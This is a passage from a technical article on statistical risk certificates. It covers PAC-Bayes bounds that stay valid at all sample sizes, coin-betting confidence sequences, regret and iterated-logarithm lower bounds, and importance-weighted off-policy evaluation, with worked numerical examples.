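The paper concludes that for bounds of this type Ville's inequality only removes a logarithmic factor. This is fair for the kl bound in the running example. At 10,000 observations, the conversion gives 3.3% and the stitched bound gives 3.1%. At 16,383, the conversion gives 3.0% and is slightly tighter than the stitched bound, which has a lag. The logarithm matters more in small samples. Li and Long use a kl bound with shares of δ/(n(n + 1)) to certify ways of running a language model on school mathematics problems, such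 as how many answers to sample before taking the most common one. With 659 labelled problems, making the bound valid at every sample size adds 13 nats to its log(1/δ) term. They certify an error rate of at most 10.9%, while the error rate on separate problems was 3.9%.

### What the reverse route requires

The conversion requires all the assumptions of the bound it starts from. The reverse route also requires exchangeable data and a fixed loss function, which the supermartingale bounds do not need.

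Exchangeability rules out systems whose failures come in runs, because two failures in a row are then more likely than two failures far apart. The leave-one-out argument does not work for these systems, because the outcomes are not equally likely to have come last. The forward bounds still apply to them.

Exchangeability is not enough for the kl bound. Suppose a site has a 50% chance of being misconfigured, and the system always fails at a misconfigured site and never fails at any other. The outcomes at the site are exchangeable, and the risk before anyone knows the configuration is 50%. But after 10,000 cases without a failure, the kl bound would give 0.13%. The kl process is still a reverse submartingale, but its expected value at time n is 2ⁿ instead of at most ξ(n). Maurer's calculation of that expected value uses independence, which is why Chugg and colleagues state Corollary 5.3 for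 independent, identically distributed data. Given the configuration, the cases are independent, so 0.13% is a valid limit on the failure rate at that site, though not on the 50% risk across sites.

The loss function must stay the same because the leave-one-out argument relies on swapping cases. If an operator adopts a stricter definition of failure halfway through a deployment, swapping an early case with a late one can change the average loss. The supermartingale bounds allow such a change in definition if the new definition is predictable.

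## Why does an imaginary bettor give tighter bounds?

The exponential behind the kl bound is not a supermartingale because it uses whichever scale parameter fits best in hindsight. A bettor likewise doesn't know in advance which stake will pay best, but some strategies leave the bettor almost as rich as if they had known, whatever the outcomes. If the claim under test is true, the bettor's money is a martingale, so Ville's inequality gives a kl bound that holds at all times, without reversing the direction of time.

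### Five rounds by hand

Suppose someone claims that a system fails on a share m of cases. Before each case, the bettor stakes a share b of their money on failure and the rest on no failure. The correct stake pays back 1/m times its size if the system fails and 1/(1 − m) times its size if it does not, and the other stake is lost. The bettor's money is therefore multiplied by b/m after a failure and by (1 − b)/(1 − m) otherwise. If the claim is true, the expected multiplier is b + (1 − b) = 1, so the money is a nonnegative martingale. A bettor who agrees with the claim sets b = m, and their money never changes.

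A simple strategy is to estimate the failure rate from the results so far, with half a failure and half a success added. After k failures in i cases, this gives b = (k + ½)/(i + 1). The strategy is named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, who published it in 1981, but Orabona and Jun (2021), in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, found that Robbins and Siegmund seem to have proposed it in 1974.

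In the table, this bettor starts with £1 and bets against a claim of 50% over five cases. The last column shows a rival who puts 20% on failure every time.

| Case | Share on failure | Outcome | Bettor's money | Rival's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | No failure | £1.00 | £1.60 |
| 2 | 1/4 | No failure | £1.50 | £2.56 |
| 3 | 1/6 | Failure | £0.50 | £1.02 |
| 4 | 3/8 | No failure | £0.63 | £1.64 |
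| 5 | 3/10 | No failure | £0.88 | £2.62 |

The bettor would have finished with the same 88p if the failure had come first or last, because under this strategy the final amount depends only on the number of failures.

### The claims that survive

The bettor can use the same shares against every possible claim at once, since only the odds differ. After these five cases, the bettor has £0.0273/(m(1 − m)⁴) against a claim of m, which is about £304 for a claim of 90% and £27 for a claim of 0.1%.

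With δ = 0.05, the operator rejects every claim against which the bettor has reached £20. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the true failure rate is ever rejected is at most 5%. The sets of claims that remain after each case form a confidence sequence. After the final case, the remaining claims run from 0.14% to 79.6%. The operator can also keep earlier rejections, because the guarantee covers all times together. The lower limit was 0.31% after the third case, so the final interval is 0.31% to 79.6%.

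This interval is very wide, but a single success still rejects every failure rate above 97.5%. Orabona and Jun prove that their intervals are never wider than 1 − δ/2. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are also special cases of betting, so the question is which betting strategy to use.

### Regret

The rival in the table bets the best fixed share in hindsight, which for 0-or-1 outcomes is the observed failure rate r, here 20%. Betting that share throughout would leave the rival with exp(n · kl(r‖m)) pounds, which is exactly the exponential behind the kl bound. The regret is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the rival's money and the actual bettor's. In the table the ratio is 3.0, so the regret is 1.1 nats.

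The strategy does worst, relative to the ideal, when all outcomes are the same. If the system never fails, the ideal bettor puts nothing on failure, and the actual bettor ends with a fraction 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × … × (2n − 1)/(2n) of the ideal amount. The inverse of this product is

Gₙ = √π Γ(n + 1)/Γ(n + ½),

where π is the number 3.14…, not the prior, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. G₅ is 4.06, and for large n, Gₙ is close to √(πn), so the regret is at most about ½ log(πn).

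Chugg and colleagues print π where the formula should have √π. The bettor starts with an even split, so after one case they have at least half the ideal bettor's money. With √π, G₁ is 2, which matches this, whereas π gives 3.5. The misprint makes the bound 0.57 nats looser but leaves it valid.

The limit also holds for graded losses. A loss ℓ between 0 and 1 multiplies the money by ℓb/m + (1 − ℓ)(1 − b)/(1 − m). The strategy amounts to splitting the £1 among bettors with every fixed share b, in proportions 1/(π√(b(1 − b))). If we multiply out the product over n cases, the ideal and actual bettors' money become sums over all possible sequences of failures and successes, with the same weights. In each term the ideal amount is at most Gₙ times the actual one, so the same is true of the totals. Thomas Cover and Erik Ordentlich proved this limit in 1996 for investors who divide their money among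 stocks. According to Orabona and Jun, no strategy can improve on this one's worst case by more than 0.92 nats.

The bettor always has at least 1/Gₙ of the ideal amount, which is easy to compute from the data, so the strategy only has to exist and nobody has to place the bets. In the five-round example, using this minimum instead of the bettor's actual money raises the upper limit from 79.6% to 81.2%.

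Researchers disagree about whether to take this shortcut. Orabona and Jun quote an argument from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) that the constants in regret bounds are usually too loose, so running well-designed strategies is better. They reply that their regret bound is nearly the best possible and allows a version whose computation per observation does not grow with the amount of data. *Uniform mean estimation for monotonic processes* (2025), which plays a separate game for each quantity in a family, also warns that running the strategies may take a lot of computation.

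### One bettor for every predictor

To obtain a PAC-Bayes bound, we give every predictor θ its own bettor, who plays against the true risk R(θ). Nobody knows R(θ), but this does not matter because the bets are imaginary. Each bettor's money Wₙ(θ) is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, so the master theorem of Chugg and colleagues applies to it. Let Wₙ*(θ) be the money of the ideal bettor against R(θ). Since log Wₙ*(θ) is at most log Wₙ(θ) + log Gₙ, the limit in the master theorem only has to grow by log Gₙ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and all posteriors at once,

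E_ρ[log Wₙ*(θ)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) + log Gₙ.

This is Theorem 1 of *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, by Kyoungseok Jang and co-authors. Writing β for (b − m)/(m(1 − m)), we can express the multiplier for a loss ℓ as 1 + β(ℓ − m). Hence

log Wₙ*(θ) = the maximum, over β from −1/(1 − R(θ)) to 1/R(θ), of Σ log(1 + β(ℓᵢ(θ) − R(θ))).

For failure scores, the left-hand side of the theorem is n times the posterior average of kl(r(θ)‖R(θ)), which is at least n · kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)). In the running example at 10,000 observations, log Gₙ is 5.2 nats and the right-hand side is 13.2 nats, which gives a certificate of 2.8%, compared with 3.1% for the stitched kl bound. At 16,383 observations, the betting bound gives 2.6%, while the stitched bound still gives 3.1% because of its lag. The betting bound has no lag and no iterated-logarithm term, and its numerator is only 0.35 nats larger than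 that of the fixed-time kl bound.

Jang and co-authors state the theorem for independent draws from one source. The martingale argument requires only that each predictor's conditional risk be constant, and Orabona and Jun assume the same for a single stream. As with the kl bound for martingales, this weaker condition helps mainly with graded losses. If the conditional risk changes, the bettor has no single R(θ) to bet against.

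### Three older bounds from one

Several well-known PAC-Bayes bounds follow from the theorem by replacing the logarithm in Wₙ* with a smaller, simpler expression. Let C be the right-hand side of the theorem.

For McAllester's bound, use log(1 + y) ≥ y − y², which holds for y ≥ −0.68. With S for the sum of the differences ℓᵢ(θ) − R(θ), the ideal log-wealth is then at least the maximum of βS − β²n, which is S²/(4n). Averaging over the posterior gives

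|R(ρ) − r(ρ)| ≤ 2√(C/n).

For Maurer's bound, note that log(1 + β(ℓ − R)) is concave in ℓ, so it lies above the straight line between its values at ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1. Replacing it with that line and choosing the best β gives n · kl(r(θ)‖R(θ)), and therefore

kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ C/n.

The third replacement keeps the squared differences, using log(1 + βx) ≥ βx + (log(1 − |β|) + |β|)x². Let V̂ be the variance of the observed losses, averaged over the posterior. The result is an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses this observed variance instead of an unknown one:

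|R(ρ) − r(ρ)| ≤ √(2CV̂)/(√n − 2C/√n) + 2C/(n − 2C), for n > 2C.

In the running example at 10,000 observations, these three bounds give 9.3%, 2.8% and 3.0%. The first is a poor use of the theorem, since applying Pinsker's inequality to the kl form also gives a simple square root, √(C/(2n)), with a certificate of 4.6%.

All three bounds hold whenever the theorem holds, so the operator can compute them all and keep the smallest without loosening any of them. If the three bounds were proved separately, the operator would have to divide δ among them, which would add log 3, or 1.1 nats, to each. Using the theorem directly gives a bound at least as tight as the best of the three.

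### Graded losses and experiments

For 0-or-1 scores, the ideal bettor's log-wealth equals n · kl(r‖m), so betting's only advantage over the kl form is its small regret. For graded losses, the advantage can be large. Suppose a grader gives each of 100 answers a score of one half, and the claimed mean loss is 60%. The kl form gives 2.0 nats of evidence against the claim, as if the scores were tosses of a fair coin. A bettor who backs low losses as heavily as possible multiplies their money by 1.25 on each answer, which gives 22 nats. Simulations with graded data in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* show the same effect, and the betting intervals adapt to both the small variance and the asymmetry of the data.

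Jang and colleagues tested their theorem in two synthetic settings, with the prior and posterior fixed beforehand. In the first, the data are fair coin tosses X, the two predictors are θ = 0 and θ = 1, and the loss is Xθ. The prior gives θ = 1 a weight of 80%, and the posterior gives it 90%. In the second, X has a standard normal distribution, θ takes seven values between −0.75 and 0.75, and the loss is a smooth function of Xθ between 0 and 1. They ran 20 repetitions at each sample size, using the powers of two from 2 to 32,768.

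The comparison included McAllester's bound, Maurer's bound, the empirical Bernstein bound of Tolstikhin and Seldin, and a 2019 bound by London and Sandler. The betting intervals were consistently the tightest, even though the other four bounds only have to hold at one sample size. A simplified version of the betting bound, which replaces the ideal log-wealth with n · kl(r(θ)‖R(θ)), matched the full version in the coin-toss setting and was tighter than Maurer's bound. With graded losses, the simplified version was close to Maurer's bound and the full version was tighter.

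These experiments barely test how much selecting a predictor loosens the bounds, because the KL divergence between posterior and prior is only 0.04 nats in the first setting and 0.15 nats in the second. A heavily trained model would have a larger KL divergence, which appears in all the bounds, so the relative advantage of betting should be smaller.

More recent evidence from language models is also mixed. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses betting, Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds to select a threshold at which a model's outputs meet a risk target. The betting bound was tighter when data were scarce, and the Bernstein bound was tighter when the variance was low. The betting bound uses a cautious strategy with limited stakes. The paper claims that this bound certifies everything the Bernstein bound does, but only in the limit of large samples.

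### Computing the certificate

The theorem limits an average of log-wealths, but an operator wants a limit on R(ρ). For a given posterior, the certificate is the largest average risk that the theorem allows. To find it, we assign each predictor a hypothetical risk m(θ) and maximise the posterior average of m(θ) while keeping the average log-wealth against these risks at or below C. Raising the hypothetical risks above the observed ones increases the log-wealth, so the limit of C nats restricts how far we can raise them.

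This is a convex programme, so standard software can solve it reliably. The logarithms of 1/m and 1/(1 − m) are convex in m, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The log-wealth at any fixed share b is therefore convex in m, and so is its maximum over b.

With a continuous set of predictors, such as the weights of a neural network, the programme has infinitely many unknowns. Jang and colleagues instead draw K groups of predictors from the posterior, with K equal to log(1/δ) rounded up, solve the programme for each group and keep the worst answer. The log-wealth has no upper limit, so one group's average could be far above the true posterior average. By Markov's inequality, a group's average is more than e times the true one with probability at most 1/e. The probability that all K groups exceed this limit is at most e⁻ᴷ, which is at most δ, so multiplying the budget by e covers this error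 with probability at least 1 − δ. A final step accounts for the difference between the average risk of the sampled predictors and R(ρ).

The procedure's overall guarantee holds with probability 1 − 3δ, so a 95% certificate requires δ = 1/60. In the running example, the budget grows from 13.2 to 38.8 nats and the certificate from 2.8% to 3.5%, even before the final step. More groups allow a smaller multiplier; with 20 groups, it is 1.23 instead of e, and the certificate is 2.9%. The final step in the printed algorithm uses log(K/(2δ)), but a two-sided guarantee for all K groups needs log(2K/δ). The difference is negligible with many draws per group. In a test with normally distributed predictors and 32 observations, the method beat Maurer's bound once there were enough draws.

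The theorem is also less useful for training. For Catoni's bound with a fixed λ, the posterior that minimises the certificate is proportional to π(θ)exp(−λr(θ)). Jang and colleagues have no such formula for their bound and leave the problem open. An operator can still train with a simpler bound and then compute the certificate with the betting bound, since the theorem holds for every posterior.

### Can the regret be smaller?

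If a claim is true, the best fixed stake β shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. By the law of the iterated logarithm, even the ideal bettor's log-wealth reaches only about log log n. This suggests putting more of the initial £1 on small stakes, as Herbert Robbins did in 1970. Orabona and Jun used a mixture of this kind with β between −1 and 1. Against a claim of 50%, such a bettor can multiply their money by at most 1.5 per case, while an unrestricted one can double it. The regret therefore grows by at least 0.29 nats with every case in an unbroken run of successes.

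In *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026) remove this weakness with a mixture that favours small stakes but puts some money on every stake. Its regret is at most of order log n on every sequence of outcomes. If the bettor's money stays bounded, the regret is eventually only about log log Vₙ, where Vₙ is the sum of squared differences between the losses and the claimed mean. They also show that splitting the £1 between any two strategies gives a regret at most a constant above the smaller of their two regrets. For an even split, the constant is log 2, or about 0.7 nats.

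In the running example, replacing log Gₙ (5.2 nats) with log log Vₙ (about 1.7 nats) would lower the certificate only from 2.8% to 2.7%. Agrawal and Ramdas also consider a single stream of data, without a prior or posterior. The log n guarantee would carry over to PAC-Bayes directly because it holds on every sequence. The log log guarantee would need more work, since a posterior may favour the predictors whose bettors have become unusually rich.

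### Replacing the KL divergence

The other large term in C is the KL divergence itself. Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace it with a quantity they call the ZCP divergence, after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis. Let x(θ) = |ρ(θ)/π(θ) − 1| be the relative change in a predictor's weight. For a positive number c,

D(ρ, π; c) = E_π[x(θ)√(log(1 + c²x(θ)²))].

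Their main bound states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for all n and all posteriors at once,

R(ρ) − r(ρ) ≤ (√2 · D(ρ, π; √(2n)/δ) + 2 + √(log(2√n/δ)))/√n.

The proof again uses one bettor per predictor, and each bettor's ideal wealth is at least exp(S²/(4n)). It replaces the Donsker–Varadhan identity with a different change of measure, suited to the exponential of a square.

The new divergence can be smaller because it depends on total variation, TV, the share of probability that the posterior has moved. It satisfies

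D(ρ, π; c) ≤ 2√(2 · TV · KL) + 2√(2 log(1 + c)) · TV.

Kuzborskij and colleagues print only half of the second term, which makes their limit too small. For example, if the posterior doubles the weight of half the predictors and drops the rest, the divergence at c = 2,800 is 4.0, but the printed limit is 3.7. Their conclusion still holds once the missing factor of 2 is restored. TV is at most 1, so the new bound is no worse than one based on √KL, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and it is better when TV is small.

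The constants matter in practice. If the posterior puts all its weight on one of 148 equally weighted predictors, TV is close to 1. With 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, the ZCP margin is about 18 points, compared with 2.6 points for the betting bound with Pinsker's inequality.

The ZCP bound helps only when the posterior stays close to the prior for most of its weight and puts a little on predictors to which the prior gave almost no probability. In one of the paper's examples, the posterior gives probability p to an option to which the prior gave only p · exp(−1/p²). With p = 1%, the KL divergence is 100 nats and TV is 1%. The ZCP margin is then 7.0 points, slightly better than the 7.4 points from the KL divergence. A simpler method gives a margin of about 3 points. The unlikely option can add at most one point to the average risk because it has only 1% of the weight, and the rest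 can be bounded with a KL divergence of zero.

The same paper's second bound yields kl and empirical Bernstein versions but is looser than the first by a power of TV. The paper leaves open whether this loss is avoidable and what the best possible divergence is. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives PAC-Bayes bounds from another family, the power-β divergences, but for a fixed sample size.

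A result by Li and Long limits how much any replacement for the KL divergence can improve the bound. They consider an operator who picks the recipe with the fewest observed errors out of M, when every recipe actually fails half the time. Any valid upper limit on the chosen recipe's error rate must then allow for at least log M nats, less ½ log n and a constant. With a uniform prior, log M is exactly the KL divergence for choosing one recipe, so for large M most of this term remains whichever divergence is used. The result gives no useful limit in the running example, because log M is only 5 nats and ½ log n is 4.6.

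## What does validity at all times cost?

A PAC-Bayes bound can hold at all times and still be as tight as a fixed-time bound at a single sample size chosen beforehand. In this sense, replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's made Catoni's bound hold at all times without loosening it, and Chugg and colleagues state that every bound they derive from a supermartingale is as tight as its fixed-time counterpart. But the law of the iterated logarithm implies that a bound valid at all times must sometimes be wider than a fixed-time one. This matters to an operator who wants a nearly optimal certificate at every sample size.

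### One chosen moment is free

*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), by Koning and van Meer, gives the first result in its most general form. Suppose a valid test of a claim ends after n cases. After each case, the operator can compute the probability that the test will reject, given the data so far and assuming that the claim is true. This running probability is a martingale under the claim, and at case n it equals the original test's verdict. The operator can therefore look at any time without losing anything at the end.

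Looking early may not help much, however. The running probability reaches 1 only when the remaining cases can no longer change the verdict, so an operator who looks early will usually find the verdict undecided. Similarly, a PAC-Bayes bound with a constant λ is loose at sample sizes far from the planned one.

### Why every moment cannot be free

For a system that fails on 2% of cases, the standard deviation of one outcome is 0.14. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed failure rate falls below the true one by almost 0.14√(2(log log n)/n) at infinitely many sample sizes n. This gap is 0.30 percentage points at 10,000 observations and 0.03 at a million. A certificate that adds a smaller margin to the observed rate for all large n will eventually be false.

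This argument only covers certificates centred on the observed rate, and some other estimate might do better. Roger Farrell ruled this out in 1964 for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes coin tosses and normal distributions with a known variance. His theorem concerns tests that may run forever and that reject a true claim with probability at most δ. Let N be the time at which such a test rejects the claim that the mean is μ₀, and suppose the true mean differs from μ₀ by Δ. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2021), in *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test*, give the theorem in a form that implies, for some arbitrarily small gaps Δ,

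E[N] ≥ about (1 − δ) · 2σ² log log(1/Δ)/Δ²,

where σ² is the variance of one observation. A test that only had to detect one known gap would need a number of cases proportional to 1/Δ². The extra factor log log(1/Δ) arises because the test has to detect every gap, however small. A confidence sequence also has to do this, since it should eventually exclude every false value. Turning the formula around, the smallest gap it can detect after n cases is of order √(log log n/n).

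Farrell's proof first shows that the best procedure depends only on a summary of the data, such as the number of failures, and then applies the law of the iterated logarithm to that summary. *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation* (Duchi and Haque, 2024) gives a proof that needs no such summary, so it also covers logistic regression and many other models.

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an estimate of the failure rate is within w(n) of the truth at every n. Duchi and Haque encode an endless message of binary digits v₁, v₂, … in the failure rate:

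θ = θ₀ + 2r(v₁/3 + v₂/9 + v₃/27 + …).

Two rates whose messages first differ at digit k are at least r/3ᵏ apart. Let n_k be the first sample size at which w(n) is less than half this distance. Digit k can then be read from the estimate. Since the estimate is accurate at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, all the digits read this way are correct with at least that probability.

Each digit is harder to read than the one before. Rates whose messages agree on the first k − 1 digits are so close that the KL divergence between them is at most of order 9⁻ᵏ per case. A standard inequality for distinguishing two distributions then shows that, averaged over messages, the probability of misreading digit k after reading all earlier digits correctly is at least

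¼ exp(−c · n_k/9ᵏ)

for some constant c. But the sum of these conditional error probabilities over all digits can be at most δ/(1 − δ), or 0.053 for δ = 0.05. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the exponential must drop below 1/k for infinitely many k. For those digits, n_k is greater than 9ᵏ log k/c. Since k is roughly proportional to log n_k, log k is close to log log n_k. The result is that w(n) is at least a constant times √(log log n/n) at infinitely many sample sizes.

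For normally distributed data, Duchi and Haque print the constant as σ√(1 − δ)/2. Their proof uses the KL divergence between messages that agree on k digits, but it needs the divergence between messages that agree on only k − 1. Correcting this makes the constant three times smaller but doesn't change the rate. They also show that a simple form of stitching over powers of two attains this rate up to a constant.

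This theorem is consistent with the bound that needs no extra width at one sample size, because the theorem requires wide margins at infinitely many sample sizes but not at any particular one.

Corenflos (2026), in *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes*, found a similar loss in a bettor's wealth. In this example, the bettor tests the claim that measurements are normally distributed with variance 1 and an unknown mean, but expects a smaller variance s². Each horizon has its own best betting strategy, and no bettor can follow them all at once. Even with the best compromise, the largest expected shortfall in log-wealth up to time T grows like (1 − s²) log log T. For s = 0.5, this leading term is 2.0 nats at a million observations. If the bettor expects a variance of at least 1, the shortfall never exceeds log s. It is zero if the claim and the bettor's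 alternative are each a single, fully specified distribution, because the same strategy is then best at every horizon. Looking early therefore causes a loss only when different horizons call for different strategies.

### The price in numbers

The function log log n grows slowly, from 2.2 at 10,000 observations to 2.6 at a million and 3.0 at a billion. At 95% confidence, every bound already contains log(1/δ) = log 20, about 3.0, which log log n does not reach until n = e²⁰, about 485 million. In the running example, the KL divergence adds another 5 nats. The choice of method matters more than this unavoidable growth, as the table shows for the kl bounds at 10,000 observations. The kl budget is the right-hand side of each bound, and the last column gives the largest failure rate the bound allows when the observed rate is 2%.

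| Bound | Valid at | Nats | kl budget | Certified failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time kl, exact constant ξ(n) | 10,000 only | 12.8 | 0.00128 | 2.79% |
| Fixed-time kl, Maurer's simpler 2√n | 10,000 only | 13.3 | 0.00133 | 2.81% |
| Betting | All times | 13.2 | 0.00132 | 2.80% |
| Stitched kl | All times | 18.5 | 0.00226 | 3.09% |
| Fixed-time kl with δ divided among all sample sizes | All times | 31.8 | 0.00318 | 3.33% |

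The stitched bound divides its nats by 8,192, the last power of two before 10,000, while the other bounds divide theirs by 10,000. The betting bound from *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* is slightly tighter than the fixed-time bound in Maurer's form and 0.01 points looser than the version with the exact constant. Even the crudest method in the table loosens the bound by only about half a percentage point.

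### The ½ log n in the fixed-time bound

The betting bound's extra 0.35 nats are less than log log n. This is consistent with the lower bounds because the fixed-time kl bound already includes most of the allowance needed for validity at all times. Its term log ξ(n) is about ½ log(πn/2), or 4.8 nats here, while the betting bound's regret is 5.2 nats. Both terms account for using the λ, or the stake, that fits best in hindsight. The best λ changes with the sample size, so a bettor who does nearly as well as the best λ at every sample size needs no further allowance for time.

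An operator who fixes λ beforehand avoids this term. With λ fixed, the exponential behind the kl bound becomes a martingale, the product over all cases of exp(−λℓᵢ)/(1 − Rᵢ + Rᵢe^(−λ)). Putting it into the master theorem and solving for the average conditional risk gives, for all times and posteriors at once,

R̄ₜ(ρ) ≤ (1 − exp(−λrₜ(ρ) − C/t))/(1 − e^(−λ)), where C = KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ).

Catoni published a fixed-time bound of this form in 2007. In the running example, C is 8.0 nats, and λ = 0.27 gives a certificate of 2.61% at 10,000 observations. The kl bound would give the same figure without its ½ log n term. Unlike the kl and betting bounds, this one allows the conditional risk to change from case to case.

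John Langford conjectured in 2002 that the kl bound holds without the ½ log n term, and the question still appears to be open. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), by Andrew Foong and co-authors, studied a general theorem that yields many PAC-Bayes bounds, each from a different convex function that compares the empirical risk with the true risk. Foong and co-authors asked how tight the theorem could be if the function could be chosen after seeing the data without any penalty, which a valid bound does not allow. The best choice was one of Catoni's bounds, and the result coincided with the kl bound without the ½ log n term. No bound from this theorem can therefore be tighter than the one Langford conjectured, but this does not prove his conjecture.

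If it is valid, the fixed-time certificate in the table would fall to 2.61%, and the betting bound would be looser than the fixed-time one by 5.2 nats, or about 0.2 percentage points. Operators can get some of this improvement without waiting for a proof by using a short list of λ values.

### Tight early or tight late

Suppose the operator chooses seven values of λ, starting at 0.02 and doubling up to 1.28, and gives each an equal share of δ. This adds log 7, or 1.9 nats, to C. All seven bounds then hold together at all times, and the operator can quote whichever is lowest. The table compares the resulting certificates for an observed failure rate that stays at 2%.

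| Observations | Best λ for that sample size, guessed in advance | λ = 0.27 throughout | Lowest of seven λ values | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.31% | 5.62% | 4.76% | 4.98% |
| 10,000 | 2.61% | 2.61% | 2.69% | 2.80% |
| 100,000 | 2.18% | 2.31% | 2.21% | 2.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.06% | 2.28% | 2.06% | 2.08% |

No single bound gives the first column of certificates, since each row needs its own guess. From 10,000 observations on, the seven-value bound is within 0.1 points of that column, and it is tighter than the betting bound in every row. But the smallest λ keeps its certificate from falling below 2.02%. An operator who wants the certificate to approach 2% has to keep adding smaller values of λ and giving each a share of δ, which is the source of the log log n term.

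A similar trade-off exists for a single stream of data with a two-sided 95% guarantee. A bound with constant λ allows 2.7 standard deviations at the sample size it is tuned for, but 13.7 at a hundred times that size. Over the same range, the normal mixture rises only from 3.0 to 3.6. Howard and colleagues prove that exact mixture bounds for sub-Gaussian data can't be lowered at some times without being raised at others, because for each bound there is a process that crosses it with probability arbitrarily close to δ. Still, one of their mixtures stays within twice the width of ordinary fixed-sample intervals over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

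Most deployments have a foreseeable minimum and maximum number of cases. Shin and colleagues use this to construct a bound for a single stream that stays close to the fixed-time one from n_min to n_max. In this interval it has the same form as the Chernoff bound, a fixed-time bound that limits n · kl(r‖R) to log(1/δ), but with a larger constant g in place of log(1/δ). To find g, solve

e^(−g) + min over k of k · exp(−g(n_min/n_max)^(1/k)) = δ,

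where k is a whole number, the number of subintervals into which the proof divides the interval. For δ = 0.05, the solutions are as follows.

| n_max/n_min | Constant g, in nats |
|---|---|
| One planned look | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.7 |

Most of the penalty comes from requiring the bound to hold over any interval of observation counts at all, and lengthening the interval adds little. The penalty depends only on the ratio of the endpoints, so it is the same for 10,000 to a million observations as for 100 to 10,000. For a single predictor chosen in advance, with 2% observed failures in 10,000 cases, an interval that ends at a million raises the certificate from 2.36% to 2.59%.

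The bound remains valid outside the interval but becomes loose. For sub-Gaussian data, the margin stays at least half its value at n_max, however many more cases follow. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend an interval that covers the whole intended duration.

They do not give a PAC-Bayes version, but a tighter form of their bound uses a nonnegative supermartingale for each claimed mean, and the master theorem could be applied to these supermartingales. The operator would then have to tune them to a guess of the KL divergence. The list of seven λ values is a simpler construction of the same kind.

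Setting a very distant end date barely narrows a bound. Howard and colleagues give a bound for sub-Gaussian data that covers cumulative variances from 1 to 10²⁰, with a failure probability of 0.025. At a cumulative variance of 10,000, it is only about 3% narrower than their closed-form bound for an unlimited horizon.

### All posteriors and all times together

Farrell, Duchi and Haque, and Corenflos all study problems in which no posterior is chosen from the data. Li and Long's lower bound covers selecting one of M recipes, but only at a single sample size. There seems to be no published lower bound on how much a PAC-Bayes bound must loosen to hold for all posteriors and all times jointly.

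The closest result is in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026), which studies predictions made by sampling from a finite set of experts. It gives an iterated-logarithm bound that holds simultaneously for all posteriors over the experts, and describes the bound's growth constant as sharp. But the random term in the bound does not depend on the posterior, so the sharpness concerns a single martingale over time. This leaves open how the loosening needed to allow any choice of posterior combines with the loosening needed to allow any choice of time.

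A rough calculation suggests that covering many predictors and covering all times add separate terms to the bound. Suppose M predictors with independent errors are followed for n cases. Each predictor's error sums at times that differ by a large factor are almost independent, so it has roughly log n separate chances to look much better than it is. A bound that covers all M log n chances must include about log(M log n) = log M + log log n nats, plus the allowance for δ. For 148 predictors and a million cases, this is 5.0 + 2.6 nats. Balsubramani's bound has the same structure, with the KL divergence in place of log M and twice the iterated logarithm. Predictors that make similar errors have fewer separate chances, so the allowance they require could be smaller.

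## What do the bounds give when a system's own choices decide what it observes?

The bounds so far assume that the operator can score every candidate predictor on every case. This is often impossible when a system acts, because the operator sees only the result of the action the system took. If a help desk's routing system sends a complaint to one department, nobody learns whether another department would have solved it. Learning theorists call this setting a contextual bandit. In each round, the system observes a context, chooses an action and learns the loss for that action only. Auditing a random sample of outputs is a simpler version of the same problem.

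A policy assigns each action a probability in each context. Off-policy evaluation estimates the risk of one policy from records collected by another, the logging policy, so an operator can assess a new policy before deploying it. Operators usually choose the new policy using the same records, and PAC-Bayes bounds allow for this kind of selection. The prior and posterior are then distributions over policies.

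### Reweighting the records

Let bᵢ(a|x) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a in context x in round i, and let θ(a|x) be the same probability under the policy θ that we want to assess. If the system takes action aᵢ in context xᵢ and incurs loss ℓᵢ, the importance weight is

wᵢ(θ) = θ(aᵢ|xᵢ)/bᵢ(aᵢ|xᵢ),

and the weighted loss is wᵢ(θ)ℓᵢ. Write L(a, x) for the expected loss of action a in context x. Given the past and the context, the expected weighted loss is

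Σₐ bᵢ(a|x) · (θ(a|x)/bᵢ(a|x)) · L(a, x) = Σₐ θ(a|x)L(a, x).

The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the expected loss under θ. Averaging over contexts gives the risk R(θ), so the differences R(θ) − wᵢ(θ)ℓᵢ form a martingale difference sequence. The logging policy may depend on all earlier rounds, as long as its probabilities are fixed before each action.

For example, suppose the routing system sends 20% of complaints to department B, which fails to solve 10% of them, and we want to assess a policy that sends every complaint to B. The weighted loss is 5 with probability 2% and otherwise 0, so its mean is 10%. If the system later sends only 5% of complaints to B, the weighted loss is 20 with probability 0.5% and otherwise 0. Its mean is still 10%, but the mean of its square rises from 0.5 to 2.

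If contexts and losses come from an unchanging source, R(θ) is constant even though the spread of the weighted losses depends on the past. The kl bound for martingales requires R(θ) to be constant. The bound was of little use for ordinary failure scores, but Flynn and colleagues describe how it extends to importance-weighted data from adaptive policies.

### What a rare action costs

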